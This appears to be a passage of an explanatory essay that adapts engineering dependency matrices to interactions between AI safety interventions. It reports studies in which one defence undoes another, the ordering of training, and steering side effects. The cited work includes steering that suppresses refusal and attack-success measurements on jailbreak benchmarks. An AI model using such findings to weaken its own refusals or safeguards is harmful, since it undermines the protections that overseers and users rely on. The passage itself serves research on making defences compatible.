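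Some authors put the source of an influence in the row instead of the column. Under that convention, the same crosses would mean that the policy needs the trained filter. Readers therefore can't tell which way the dependencies in a directed matrix run unless they know which convention it uses.

Matrices of physical parts are often symmetric, because if a radiator touches a fan, the fan touches the radiator. But heat and electrical signals can flow one way, so some of these matrices need both halves. Engineers reorder the parts to put closely connected ones together, not to show a sequence in time. The crosses then form blocks along the diagonal. Each block is a candidate module, a group of parts with few links to the rest that one team or supplier can design.

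### When one number per pair was not enough

Thomas Pimmler and Steven Eppinger applied this method to a car's climate-control system in 1994. They scored every pair of parts from −2 to +2 on four types of interaction: the need to be near each other, and the exchange of energy, information and material. A score of +2 means the product can't work without the interaction, 0 means the interaction makes no difference, and −2 means the designers have to prevent it. Grouping the parts by exchange of material gives three modules, which handle air at the front of the car, refrigerant, and air in the cabin.

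The separate scores matter when a pair has both good and bad interactions. The radiator and the condenser both need air from the engine fan, so it helps to put them in the same airstream, but heat from one makes the other work less well. For illustration, a team might score the pair +2 for position, +2 for material and −2 for energy. The total is +2, the same as for two parts that only need a wire to exchange a signal. From the totals alone, the team couldn't tell which pair needs somebody to manage the heat. Safety training and a monitor could also interact in both good and bad ways. If training makes a model give fewer harmful answers, reviewers have fewer alarms to check, but also fewer real cases for tuning the monitor.

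Later engineers took the separation further. *Comparing Matrix-Based and Graph-Based Representations for Product Design* (Tilstra, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) describes a DSM with a separate layer for each type of interaction. Its sample model of a cordless drill has 13 parts and at least a dozen layers, including mechanical energy, control signals and alignment. Software takes the engineer through every relevant pair in turn. This is an advantage over drawing a network, where people add links as they think of them and may miss some once there are more than about 50 parts. But Tilstra and colleagues found matrices worse at showing flows that branch, and preferred networks for explaining a system to people who don't know it.

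### How a change spreads

In *Predicting Change Propagation in Complex Design*, Clarkson, Simons and Eckert (2004) used a directed DSM to predict what else engineers will have to redesign if a customer wants one part changed. Each cell holds two numbers, a likelihood and an impact. The likelihood is the average probability that a change in one part leads to a change in a second part across their shared interface. The impact is the average proportion of the second part's design work that engineers then have to redo. Multiplying the two gives the direct risk. The numbers come from records of past changes or from the judgment of experienced designers.

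Brahma, Wynn and Isaksson (2026), in *Change Propagation Analysis Considering Design Margins*, restate the method with a hairdryer as the example. These are the likelihoods, impacts and direct risks for three of its six parts, with the source of the change in the column:

| Affected part | Change in power supply | Change in motor | Change in fan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Power supply** | | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | none |
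| **Motor** | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| **Fan** | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | |

No pair has the same risk in both directions. For example, a new power supply will very probably require a new motor, but a new motor seldom requires a new power supply.

The direct risk from the power supply to the fan is small, but a change can also reach the fan through the motor. The formula for the combined risk to a part is

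R = 1 − Πᵤ(1 − σᵤlᵤiᵤ)

where u runs over the parts directly connected to the affected part. For each of them, σᵤ is the probability that the change reaches u at all, lᵤ is the likelihood that it passes on from u, and iᵤ is the impact if it does.

Consider only the three parts in the table. The route through the motor has a risk of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, more than three times that of the direct route. Together they give

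R = 1 − (1 − 0.09)(1 − 0.324) ≈ 0.38

The same calculation without the impacts gives a combined likelihood of 1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.68. Dividing the risk by this likelihood gives a combined impact of about 0.57. In the opposite direction, a change to the fan can reach the power supply only through the motor, with a risk of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.16. A team that looked only at the direct entries would wrongly expect a new power supply to have little effect on the fan.

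When Brahma and colleagues include all six parts, the risk from power supply to fan rises to 0.89. That figure is probably too high. Four parts connect directly to the fan, and even if a change were certain to reach all of them, the formula above would give only 0.80. Brahma and colleagues use a recursive version that treats chains as independent even when they share a link, so it can count the same risk several times. Both calculations use the same entries for single pairs but combine them by different rules, which the matrix does not contain.

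Multiplying along a chain also assumes that a change has the same consequences whatever caused it. A motor redesigned for a new voltage might keep its old shaft and work with the same fan, while a motor with a thicker shaft would need a new fan. The 0.6 for motor to fan is an average over such cases. An AI team would have the same problem if it measured how safety training affects interpretability and how interpretability affects oversight, then multiplied the two. The training might change an aspect of interpretability that the overseers never use.

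### What the helicopter showed

Clarkson and colleagues developed the method in a case study at Westland Helicopters. They represented a helicopter as 19 systems. A team planning a change to the weapons and defensive system, for instance, could then rank the other 18 by risk. *Heuristics for Change Prediction* (Keller, Eckert and Clarkson, 2006) reports that 30% of the possible direct links existed. Most likelihoods were very small and a few were very large.

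Keller and colleagues then checked whether the pairs with the highest combined likelihoods were also separated by the fewest links. For the helicopter, 87% were, compared with 47% for a diesel engine. A few strong direct links probably determined most of the helicopter's ranking, whereas indirect chains mattered much more in the engine. A team therefore has to measure the links to find out how much indirect chains matter in its own system.

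Helicopter design also provided an early example of a dependency that changes during a project. Eckert and colleagues found that designers typically gave many components a safety margin of 25%, which gradually shrank during the project. A component can absorb a small change while some margin is left, but it passes changes on to its neighbours once the margin is gone.

Brahma and colleagues add margins, which the standard method leaves out. They give each part of the hairdryer an assumed margin and calculate the probability that a typical change exceeds it. They keep the direct likelihoods and impacts the same, but the risk from power supply to fan drops from 0.89 to 0.20, because the parts in between absorb most changes. The risk from power supply to motor, which is mainly direct, drops only from 0.92 to 0.82. So a total calculated from pairs can be badly wrong even when every pairwise entry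 is right, if it leaves out a property of the items between them.

The calculation also becomes unwieldy as the number of parts grows. For a diesel engine with 41 parts and 254 direct links, Keller and colleagues estimate about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible paths. Limiting paths to six steps still leaves almost two million. This isn't a problem with four AI properties, but it might be with a table of 40 interventions.

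The inputs are also uncertain, because people are poor at estimating probabilities. Keller and colleagues question how far to trust an exact algorithm that runs on such estimates. *Effect of Expert Data Variability in the Change Prediction Method* reports that variation in the experts' numbers significantly changes how the method ranks risks. A plot of the combined risks also doesn't show whether a high value comes from a direct link or a chain. An engineer needs to know which, since the remedy for a chain may be to give the part in the middle more margin.

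*A method to assess the effects of engineering change propagation* (Koh, Caldwell and Clarkson, 2012) later combined this method with the house of quality, so engineers can use both tools together.

### Two meanings of "higher-order"

Writers on the DSM use "higher-order" to mean either indirect chains, such as the route from power supply to fan, or relations that join three or more parts at once. A matrix of pairs contains enough information to find the chains but not the joint relations.

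To find chains, write 1 for each cross and 0 for each blank, and multiply the matrix M by itself. The entry in row i and column j of the result is

(M²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ MᵢₖMₖⱼ

which is the number of two-step routes from j to i. In the filter project, the entry for release notes and training is 2, because the notes depend on training through the threshold and also through the test attacks. M³ counts the three-step routes, and so on.

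In *Higher Order Interactions*, Phelan, Summers and colleagues (2015) studied how quickly a matrix fills up as longer chains are counted. For thirteen products, they counted the pairs of parts that are physically connected within one step, two steps and so on. In a pen with seven parts, a third of the pairs touch directly, 57% are connected within two steps, and all are connected within five.

| Product | Parts | Directly connected | Within two steps | Steps until every pair is connected |
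| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer mouse | 12 | 26% | 86% | 3 |
| Pen | 7 | 33% | 57% | 5 |
| Blender | 43 | 8% | 33% | 6 |
| Brake subsystem | 11 | 20% | 44% | 7 |

The arrangement of a product's parts affects how quickly its matrix fills more than the number of parts does. Most parts of the mouse attach to a single body, so any part can reach any other in a few steps. The parts of the pen are stacked in a line, so the path between two parts can be longer. The matrices for all thirteen products eventually filled completely. The matrix for a set of 395 car configuration options levelled off with only 16% of the pairs connected, because many groups of options have no rules linking them to other groups.

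Safety, interpretability, robustness and oversight are more likely to resemble the pen than the car options. Suppose safety affects interpretability, interpretability affects oversight, oversight affects robustness, and robustness affects safety. Those four links, out of a possible twelve, are enough for every property to affect every other within three steps. Saying that everything is connected would then be true but useless. The team would need to know how strong each chain is, which requires measuring the size of each effect as well as marking with a cross that it exists.

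*Factored Dependency Structure Matrix for Representation of Multi-Connection Systems* (Roh, Etzenbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a table that can record joint relations. Each column is a variable, such as the voltage or current at one point in a circuit. Each row is an equation that the variables must satisfy, and it can mark any number of them. In the paper's example, one row shows that the current through one resistor equals the current through a second resistor plus the current into an amplifier. This is a single relation among three components, but an ordinary DSM records it as three crosses, one for each pair.

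Taking powers of the matrix cannot recover whether parts interact jointly or only in pairs. Suppose three parts share one equation in one system, while in another system each pair of three parts has its own equation. In a factored matrix, the first system has the single row (1, 1, 1), and the second has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). An ordinary DSM can be built from either matrix by counting the equations that each pair of parts shares. That count is one for every pair in both systems, so their DSMs are identical, and any calculation that starts from the DSM will give the same result for both. A joint equation does not always produce an outcome that is absent from every pair, but an ordinary DSM cannot show whether it does.

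Roh and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a circuit made of an amplifier and two resistors. One resistor carries part of the output back to the input, and this feedback keeps the output under control. Without it, the output in theory becomes infinite. Disconnecting either end of that resistor breaks the feedback with the same result, but the DSMs for the two breaks are quite different. Disconnecting the input end removes the link between the two resistors. Disconnecting the output end leaves each component connected to both of the others, as in the working circuit, so a table that records only whether components are connected is identical for the working circuit and the failed one. The factored matrices for the two breaks differ in only 2 of 35 entries, both of which concern currents.

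The same loss can also affect clustering. In a circuit with two amplifying stages of three components each, one grouping of the DSM puts a resistor from the second stage in both modules. This grouping has more crosses inside the blocks than the natural one, but the resistor plays no role in the first stage. The factored matrix gives the grouping that an electrical engineer would expect.

The factored matrix also has limits. Roh and colleagues concede that it can be unclear what counts as one variable or one equation. The matrix records which variables an equation contains but not the equation's form, so a linear relation looks the same as one with a sudden threshold. Building the matrix also requires knowing the equations, such as Ohm's law in circuit design, and nobody has an equation that connects safety, interpretability and oversight.

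### What merging hides

A DSM can describe a system in fine or coarse detail. Engineers merge parts into larger units to keep the table readable and the calculations manageable. For AI, the level of detail matters more than any other choice about the table, because "safety" and "oversight" are very coarse items. Oversight alone could include human review, automated monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

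*Predicting Change Propagation on Different Levels of Granularity* (Ariyo, Keller and colleagues, 2007) merges the 41 parts of a diesel engine into ten systems. It calculates the likelihoods of change between systems from experts' estimates for the parts. Experts were not asked for new estimates for whole systems, because people judge large units by rough resemblance and their answers would not agree with their estimates for the parts. The probability that one part changes a system is the probability that it changes at least one part of that system. The probability that system A changes system B is the average, over the parts of A, of the probability that each part changes B.

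If one part of A changes B with probability 0.8 and another never does, the entry is their average, 0.4, which is wrong for both parts. The average also assumes that changes are equally likely to start in any part of A. Unlike likelihoods, the side effects of AI interventions can be negative, so the opposite effects of two monitoring methods could average out to zero, like the two effects of the rifle's mass.

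Merging can even create a chain that does not exist. Suppose new safety training always requires new guidance for human reviewers, and a change to the automated monitor always requires a new prompt filter, but changes to the guidance and the monitor never affect each other. If guidance and monitor are merged into "oversight", then by the rules of Ariyo and colleagues, safety training changes oversight with probability 1, and oversight changes the filter with probability 0.5. Multiplying these gives a 50% chance that new safety training leads to a new filter, when the true chance is zero. Ariyo and colleagues avoid this error by tracing chains among the parts before merging them. A team that starts with coarse items cannot do this because it has no entries for the individual parts.

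Sometimes merging does little harm. Yassine, Worren and colleagues tested it in *Aggregation of multiple-level DSMs* (2022), using a hypothetical software firm with 24 people in eight teams. They calculated the coordination cost of grouping the teams into departments by function and by product. In the full matrix, the costs were 1,247 by function and 1,197 by product. After they merged people into teams, the costs were 80 and 48. Grouping by product had the lower cost both times, but its advantage grew from 4% to 40%, partly because the merged matrix leaves out all the coordination inside teams. The simplest kind of merging also enters a single cross whether it replaces one cross or three, so weak and strong links look the same. Yassine and colleagues recommend writing the number of crosses in the cell instead.

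They also suggest using data from one level below the decision. A manager grouping teams into departments needs to know how the teams interact, but can ignore individuals unless a team might have to be split. By the same rule, someone choosing between two monitoring methods needs entries for the methods or their parts. A table whose smallest item is "oversight" is too coarse for that decision because both methods are in the same row.

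## Does an effect run equally in both directions?

Two interventions on an AI system can affect each other unequally, as the power supply and motor do in the hairdryer that Brahma and colleagues analysed. A symmetric matrix cannot show this difference because it uses the same value for both directions. The order in which a team applies the interventions can also change the result, and a symmetric matrix cannot show that either.

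### Unequal cross-effects and order effects

Cross-effects are unequal when improving property A changes B by a different amount, or in a different direction, than improving B changes A. Suppose a chatbot has a filter that blocks suspicious prompts and a monitor that reads the answers. The filter stops the crudest attacks, so the monitor sees only the subtle ones and catches a smaller share of them. The monitor never touches the prompts, so it has no effect on the filter. The order in which the team installs the two doesn't matter, though, because the finished system is the same.

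An order effect is a difference between applying A then B and applying B then A. It can occur even when the cross-effects are equal. For example, a model might have a single adjustable number, which starts at 0.5. Training for A moves the number halfway to 0, and training for B moves it halfway to 1. Applied alone, each leaves the number 0.75 away from the other's target, so the cross-effects are the same size. A then B takes the number to 0.25 and then to 0.625. B then A takes it to 0.75 and then to 0.375. The model ends up closer to the target of whichever training came last.

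The consequences depend on what a cell holds:

| Content of the cell | If cross-effects are unequal | If there is an order effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation across models | Still symmetric | Still symmetric |
| Joint feasibility | Still symmetric | Still symmetric, if the search covers both orders |
| Cross-effect | Needs two entries | No change, if each intervention is tested alone |
| Interaction effect | Still symmetric | Needs two entries |

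Correlations and joint feasibility are symmetric because they describe finished systems, regardless of how they were built. The interaction effect needs two entries because the outcome of combining two interventions depends on which is applied first.

### Why the order of training matters

Most training follows the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters raises its error fastest. One step of training on data A moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_A, where g_A is the gradient and η is the step size. The next step, on data B, starts from this new point, where B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The term H_B, called the Hessian, describes how B's gradient changes as the parameters move. Training on A and then B therefore ends at about

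θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Swapping the letters gives the end point for the other order, and subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

For the model with one number, where the step size is 0.5, this gives 0.25, the gap between 0.625 and 0.375. Exchanging A and B reverses the sign of the expression, so a symmetric matrix can't represent it unless it is zero. If the team trains on both sets of data in the same step, the parameters move by −η(g_A + g_B), which is the same whichever set is called A. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) likewise distinguish two updates applied together, which depend on the symmetric part of their interaction, from two applied in sequence, which depend on the antisymmetric part.

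Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the formula to predict which of two orders would give the lower error on a chosen target. With one training step on each dataset, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time for instruction tuning and 98.9% for preference training. With 20 steps on each, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The prediction also depends on the target, so one order can be better for safety and the other for privacy. A matrix of order effects therefore covers only one outcome, as does a matrix of interaction effects.

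Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested nine models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. The update size at which order began to matter varied about a thousandfold across models and pairs of tasks, so there is no general size below which a team can safely ignore order. When they used separate data for prediction, training and measurement, the formula failed to predict the effects. Running both orders is still more reliable than using the formula.

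Order can also matter because some methods train a model on text it generates itself, so an earlier stage changes the next stage's data. For example, *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make a model much more capable, yet cause later training with a teacher model to damage it.

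### Six defences in 144 sequences

Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, had already found conflicts between methods of proving who owns a model and defences for privacy and robustness. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, provide the most direct evidence on order. Their evaluation framework, ConflictEval, covers two defences for each of three risks:

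| Risk | Defence | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | DPO | Trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones |
| Safety | CAT | Trains the model to stay safe when small changes are made to the numerical form of a prompt |
| Privacy | NPO | Makes the text to be forgotten less likely as an answer |
| Privacy | RMU | Disrupts the model's internal representation of that text |
| Fairness | Unbias | Trains the model to unlearn stereotypes |
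| Fairness | TV | Subtracts the parameter change that biased training data would produce |

The researchers used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between one and eight billion parameters. They first trained every model on facts about fictitious authors, so that the privacy defences had known facts to remove. Then they applied every ordered pair of defences that target different risks, which gave 24 sequences per model and 144 in all.

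They measured three risks, where a higher score is worse. Safety risk is the share of 404 dangerous prompts that got a harmful answer. Privacy risk is how much of the text about the fictitious authors the model could still predict. Fairness risk is how far the model's choices between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences are from an even split.

Write M₀ for the original model, M₁ for the model after the first defence and M₂ for the model after both. If S₁ is the risk that the first defence targets, the Relative Regression Rate is

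RRR = [S₁(M₂) − S₁(M₁)] / [S₁(M₀) − S₁(M₁)]

The RRR is the increase in risk from the second defence divided by the reduction from the first. An RRR of 1 means the risk has returned to its original level, and a negative RRR means the second defence lowered it further. Meng and colleagues call a sequence a conflict if the second defence reduces its own target risk but the RRR is positive.

On the smallest Llama model, DPO cut the safety risk from 0.654 to 0.467. RMU then raised it to 0.525, which reversed 0.058 of the 0.187 reduction, for an RRR of 0.310. When the researchers applied RMU first and DPO second, the RRR was −0.058, because DPO reduced the privacy risk a little further.

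In all, 57 of the 144 sequences were conflicts:

| Risk treated first | Conflicts | Sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 30 | 48 |
| Safety | 18 | 48 |
| Privacy | 9 | 48 |

Counting each pair of defences on each model as one case gives 72 cases. The defences conflicted in only one order in 35 cases, in both orders in 11, and in neither in 26. If the results of the two orders were unrelated, we would expect about 34, 11 and 26. A team that knows two defences conflict in one order therefore learns almost nothing about the other order, but a symmetric matrix has the same value for both.

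These counts need some caution because Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once. Another run with different random choices could turn a small positive RRR negative, and 19 of the 57 conflicts reversed less than 5% of the earlier gain. Leaving those out removes seven of the nine conflicts in which privacy came first, but it strengthens the asymmetry, with 30 cases of conflict in only one order and four in both. CAT undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all 12 sequences where it followed a fairness defence, which is too consistent to be noise. When the fairness defence came second, it undid part of CAT's safety gain in six of 12 sequences.

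The effect depended on the model as well as the order. Applying NPO after DPO gave an RRR of 0.697 on the smaller Gemma model, so most of the safety gain disappeared. On the larger Gemma model, the same sequence gave an RRR of −0.314, and safety risk fell from 0.267 to 0.144. The two models also come from different generations of Gemma, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Of the 24 possible sequences, two were conflicts on all six models, three on none, and 19 on only some. The number of conflicts per model ranged from three on the larger Llama to 13 on the smaller Gemma.

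### Separating the two asymmetries

The figures of 0.310 and −0.058 on the smallest Llama model show that compatibility depends on direction, but comparing them mixes the two asymmetries. The first is a fraction of a safety gain and the second is a fraction of a privacy gain, so they differ in both the order and the property measured. Each asymmetry can be examined separately using the underlying risk scores.

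To compare cross-effects, we need to measure what each defence does alone to the original model. On the smaller Gemma model, CAT, which is meant to improve safety, also cut the privacy risk from 0.984 to 0.148. NPO, which is meant to improve privacy, raised the safety risk from 0.569 to 0.808. A symmetric matrix would have to combine this large benefit and serious harm into one value for the pair.

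To see an order effect, we need to compare the same risk at the end of both sequences. These are the scores for DPO and RMU on the smallest Llama model:

| Defences applied | Safety risk | Privacy risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.654 | 0.704 |
| DPO only | 0.467 | 0.701 |
| RMU only | 0.639 | 0.072 |
| DPO, then RMU | 0.525 | 0.066 |
| RMU, then DPO | 0.555 | 0.036 |

RMU slightly lowered the safety risk of the original model but raised the risk of the model already trained with DPO. The sign of the matrix entry for RMU's effect on safety therefore depends on the starting model. The interaction effect on safety also depends on the training order. It is 0.073 if DPO comes first and 0.103 if RMU does.

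Applying DPO and then RMU produced a conflict, because RMU reversed part of DPO's effect, but this order still ended with a lower safety risk than the reverse. RMU weakened DPO more when it came first. DPO cut the safety risk by 0.187 on the original model but by only 0.083 after RMU. The RRR doesn't capture this loss because it measures how well the first defence survives, not how well the second one works.

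The same problem is worse for DPO and NPO on the smaller Gemma model. NPO followed by DPO had an RRR of zero and does not count as a conflict, but it raised the safety risk from 0.569 to 0.608. DPO followed by NPO had an RRR of 0.697 but lowered the safety risk to 0.519. A team that chose the order with the lower RRR would get slightly better privacy but a less safe model than it started with.

### How a later defence undoes an earlier one

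Meng and colleagues propose that some conflicts occur because the second defence reverses changes that the first made to the model's internal representations. For each risk, they looked for a direction in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. For safety, this was the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. They kept directions along which a push changed the model's risk, then checked whether the first defence relied on moving the activations along them. Finally, they measured whether the second defence moved the activations further the same way or back again:

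Σab / Σa²

Here a is the shift from the first defence, b is the shift from the second, and the sums run over test examples and the model's layers. A negative score means the shifts mostly oppose each other.

They applied this test to 11 selected sequences. The score was negative in all eight where protection weakened and positive in the three where it didn't. But its size was a poor guide to the size of the change, since a score of −0.05 went with the RRR of 0.697 and a score of −1.69 with the RRR of 0.310. Because there were only 11 sequences and they were selected, these results can't show how common this mechanism is.

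A further experiment supports the explanation. The researchers repeated the second stage of training for six conflicts, this time penalising shifts that opposed those of the first defence. The RRR fell to about zero or below in every case. On the smaller Gemma model, for example, the RRR for NPO after DPO fell from 0.697 to zero. The second defence still kept about 97% or more of its benefit. An entry in a directed matrix therefore describes two procedures as implemented, and changing the second can remove the conflict.

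### Editing, compression and unlearning

Order effects had already appeared with other interventions. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning. Editing changes particular facts that a model has learned, compression makes the model smaller, and unlearning removes dangerous knowledge. Most of the work used a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

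If κ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well an intervention has worked, their measure of order sensitivity is

|κ(i, then j) − κ(j, then i)|

A second measure, order-free error, is the distance between a perfect score and the better of the two orders. Together they give the score for each order. These are results for the share of edits that succeeded, where fine-tuning and MEMIT are editing methods:

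| Combination | Better order | Other order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning and GPTQ (compression) | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| MEMIT and Wanda (compression) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning and gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning and RMU (unlearning) | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Compression made edits less successful, and more compression did more damage. It also made unlearning harder, so unlearning generally worked better before compression. For editing, the best order depended on the compression method. GPTQ and AWQ both store a model's parameters with fewer bits, but editing worked better before GPTQ and after AWQ. A matrix with a single row for "compression" would hide this difference. The choice of outcome could also hide the effect of order, since reversing the order of MEMIT (an editing method) and Wanda (a compression method) made almost no difference to scores on a test of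 general knowledge.

The researchers had to compress a model again after editing or unlearning, so the figures compare two practical procedures that differ in more than the order of their steps.

Order sensitivity fits in a symmetric matrix because taking the absolute value removes the sign. An entry of 0.36 shows that order matters a good deal for fine-tuning and GPTQ, but it doesn't show whether the team should edit first. Order-free error has the same limit because it gives the better score but not the order that produced it.

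### When nobody records the direction

Engineers who protect power plants and other physical systems have a similar problem with safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attacks). *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys fourteen methods of modelling the two together. Its running example is a door that needs to be unlocked during a fire but locked against burglars. That conflict runs both ways, but Kolb and colleagues warn that one property can reinforce the other without the reverse being true.

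Some of the modelling methods can represent influence in only one direction. They start with a diagram of how accidents happen and attach diagrams of attacks to its lowest branches. The combined diagram can show an attack causing an accident, but not a safety event affecting an attack. A link may therefore be missing only because the method can't represent it. Kolb and colleagues ask for definitions that record each interaction's direction, its strength and whether it is positive or negative.

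*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers study the influence of security on safety much more often than the reverse. In a symmetric matrix based on this literature, the single cell for safety and security would mostly reflect the influence of security on safety, though it is supposed to cover both directions.

### Could a cell hold the worse direction?

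A possible defence of the symmetric matrix is that each cell can hold the worse of the two results. For the RRR, that would be

W(A, B) = max[RRR(A, then B), RRR(B, then A)]

This is symmetric by construction, and it keeps a useful warning. In the study by Meng and colleagues, 46 of the 72 cases would have a positive entry in at least one order where the second defence also worked. The warning matters most to a team that can't control the order, for instance because requests to delete personal data might arrive before or after a round of safety training.

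The cell loses the information about which order to choose, and 35 of those 46 cases had an order without a conflict. Two pairs on the larger Llama model show how much this can matter:

| Sequence | RRR | Final safety risk | Other final risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbias, then CAT | 0.724 | 0.338 | 0.273 (fairness) |
| CAT, then Unbias | −0.105 | 0.228 | 0.098 (fairness) |
| NPO, then DPO | −0.463 | 0.672 | 0.253 (privacy) |
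| DPO, then NPO | −0.681 | 0.409 | 0.033 (privacy) |

A symmetric matrix would record 0.724 for Unbias and CAT, which might lead a cautious team to reject the combination. But applying CAT first gave lower risks for both safety and fairness, far below the original 0.705 and 0.342, respectively.

For DPO and NPO, the cell would hold −0.463, which does not indicate a problem because neither defence weakened the other's earlier protection. But applying NPO first left much higher risk on both measures. Recording the worse final level of each risk, instead of the worse RRR, would show the danger, though the team would still need to know which order to avoid.

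The symmetric version also doesn't save any experiments. A team has to run both orders to find out which is worse, and those two results are the numbers a directed matrix needs.

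## Does a cell keep its sign when the model, method or measure changes?

Other teams can use a cell in a directed matrix only if it also holds for their systems. Experiments by Meng and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will, since most of their sequences of defences conflicted on some models but not on others. Broader measurements show the same instability when researchers change the method or the test. A cell can still warn a team of a side effect if only its size varies, but a change in sign can lead the team to do the wrong thing.

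### Steering one behaviour and scoring the others

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers compare the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and find a direction that separates the two sets of activations. They then add that direction to the model's activations, or remove it from them, while the model generates its answers.

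Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They had five aims: to suppress refusal of harmful requests, to reduce explicit bias, to reduce implicit bias, and to reduce two kinds of hallucination. In one kind the model contradicts text that the user supplied, and in the other it makes claims that nothing supports. After steering towards one aim, they scored the model on the other behaviours too, using 18 datasets that cover matters from flattery to political opinions. They summarise the side effects as

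Entanglement = √[average of (score with steering − score without)²]

where the average runs over the datasets outside the target. Squaring removes the sign, so a high figure means that steering changed other behaviours a great deal, for better or worse. The signs appear only in the individual results.

Many of those signs depend on the model. Steering against contradictions reduced them in both Gemma and Llama, but it made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. Political shifts from hallucination steering ranged from 28% towards the left to 25% towards the right. Averaging two models with opposite shifts could give a cell close to zero. These swings were largest without the filter that normally rejects steering if it changes answers to ordinary prompts too much.

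Even the diagonal entries, for effects on the intended target, changed sign. Siu and colleagues divide the improvement on the target by the entanglement. Entanglement is never negative, so a negative ratio means that steering made its own target worse. These are the ratios for steering against hallucination:

| Steering method | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ACE** | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
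| **CAA** | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| **DIM** | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| **LAT** | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| **PCA** | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |

Four of the five methods increased hallucination in Gemma, while all five reduced it in the other two models.

Changing the method can change a cell's sign even when the model stays the same. In Llama, steering against unsupported claims with PCA also reduced contradictions, but doing so with CAA increased them. CAA takes the average difference between activations for contrasting answers, while PCA takes the direction in which the activations vary most. A matrix row labelled "reducing hallucination" would include both methods.

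Other cells were much steadier. Average changes in reasoning scores stayed below 2% whatever the target. Suppressing refusal usually made social behaviour worse, for example by increasing flattery, and this held across three sizes of Qwen. But a team can't flip the sign of that entry to predict the effect of increasing refusal. Pushing a model the other way along the same direction also makes it refuse harmless requests, so Siu and colleagues left that test out.

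### Safety tests that disagree

A model's safety can appear to rise or fall depending on which test researchers use. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found this with a technique that steers a model during training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples that display an unwanted trait, and add the direction for that trait throughout. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, fine-tuning changes the parameters less to produce it. They then remove the direction, which should leave the model with less of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples would.

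Earlier work had recommended the technique because it preserved scores on a test of general knowledge. Tang and colleagues added three tests of whether a model complies with unsafe requests, and tried 13 steering strengths on three models. For sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user, two of the tests gave these rates of unsafe compliance without steering and at full strength:

| Model | HarmBench | XSTest |
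| --- | --- | --- |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → 6.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the rise of 3.7 points on Llama could be chance. The 17-point rise on the largest model is less likely to be. On that model, the score on the third test, StrongREJECT, fell from 67% to 61%. Steering against sycophancy therefore made the same model somewhat safer, no safer or much less safe, depending on the test. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a team that checked only those would have missed the changes in safety.

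Steering against hallucination gave a clearer result. HarmBench attack success fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama, from 72.3% to 4.4% on the smaller Qwen and from 91.2% to 6.3% on the larger one. But these reductions depend on the starting point Tang and colleagues used. On Llama, attack success before steering was 61% after fine-tuning on hallucination examples, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on sycophancy examples. The hallucination examples had apparently damaged refusal, and much of the benefit of steering may have come from repairing that damage. There is little reason to expect the same gain on an undamaged model.

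*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested a similar technique on three Qwen3.5 models. In the largest, which has 35 billion parameters, the technique cut sycophancy by 62.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers. Refusal of plainly harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in that model and fell in the smallest. Adding randomly chosen features during training sometimes improved refusal just as much, so the gains may have been unrelated to sycophancy.

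The researchers then repeated the requests with an added sentence urging the model to comply. A selected version of the largest model now refused 41.1% more often than the version with ordinary fine-tuning, which recovered about 95% of the refusals lost by training on sycophantic answers. For the same model, a cell for the effect of less sycophancy on safety could therefore show almost no effect or a large benefit, depending on whether the test includes social pressure.

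### One instruction in sixteen languages

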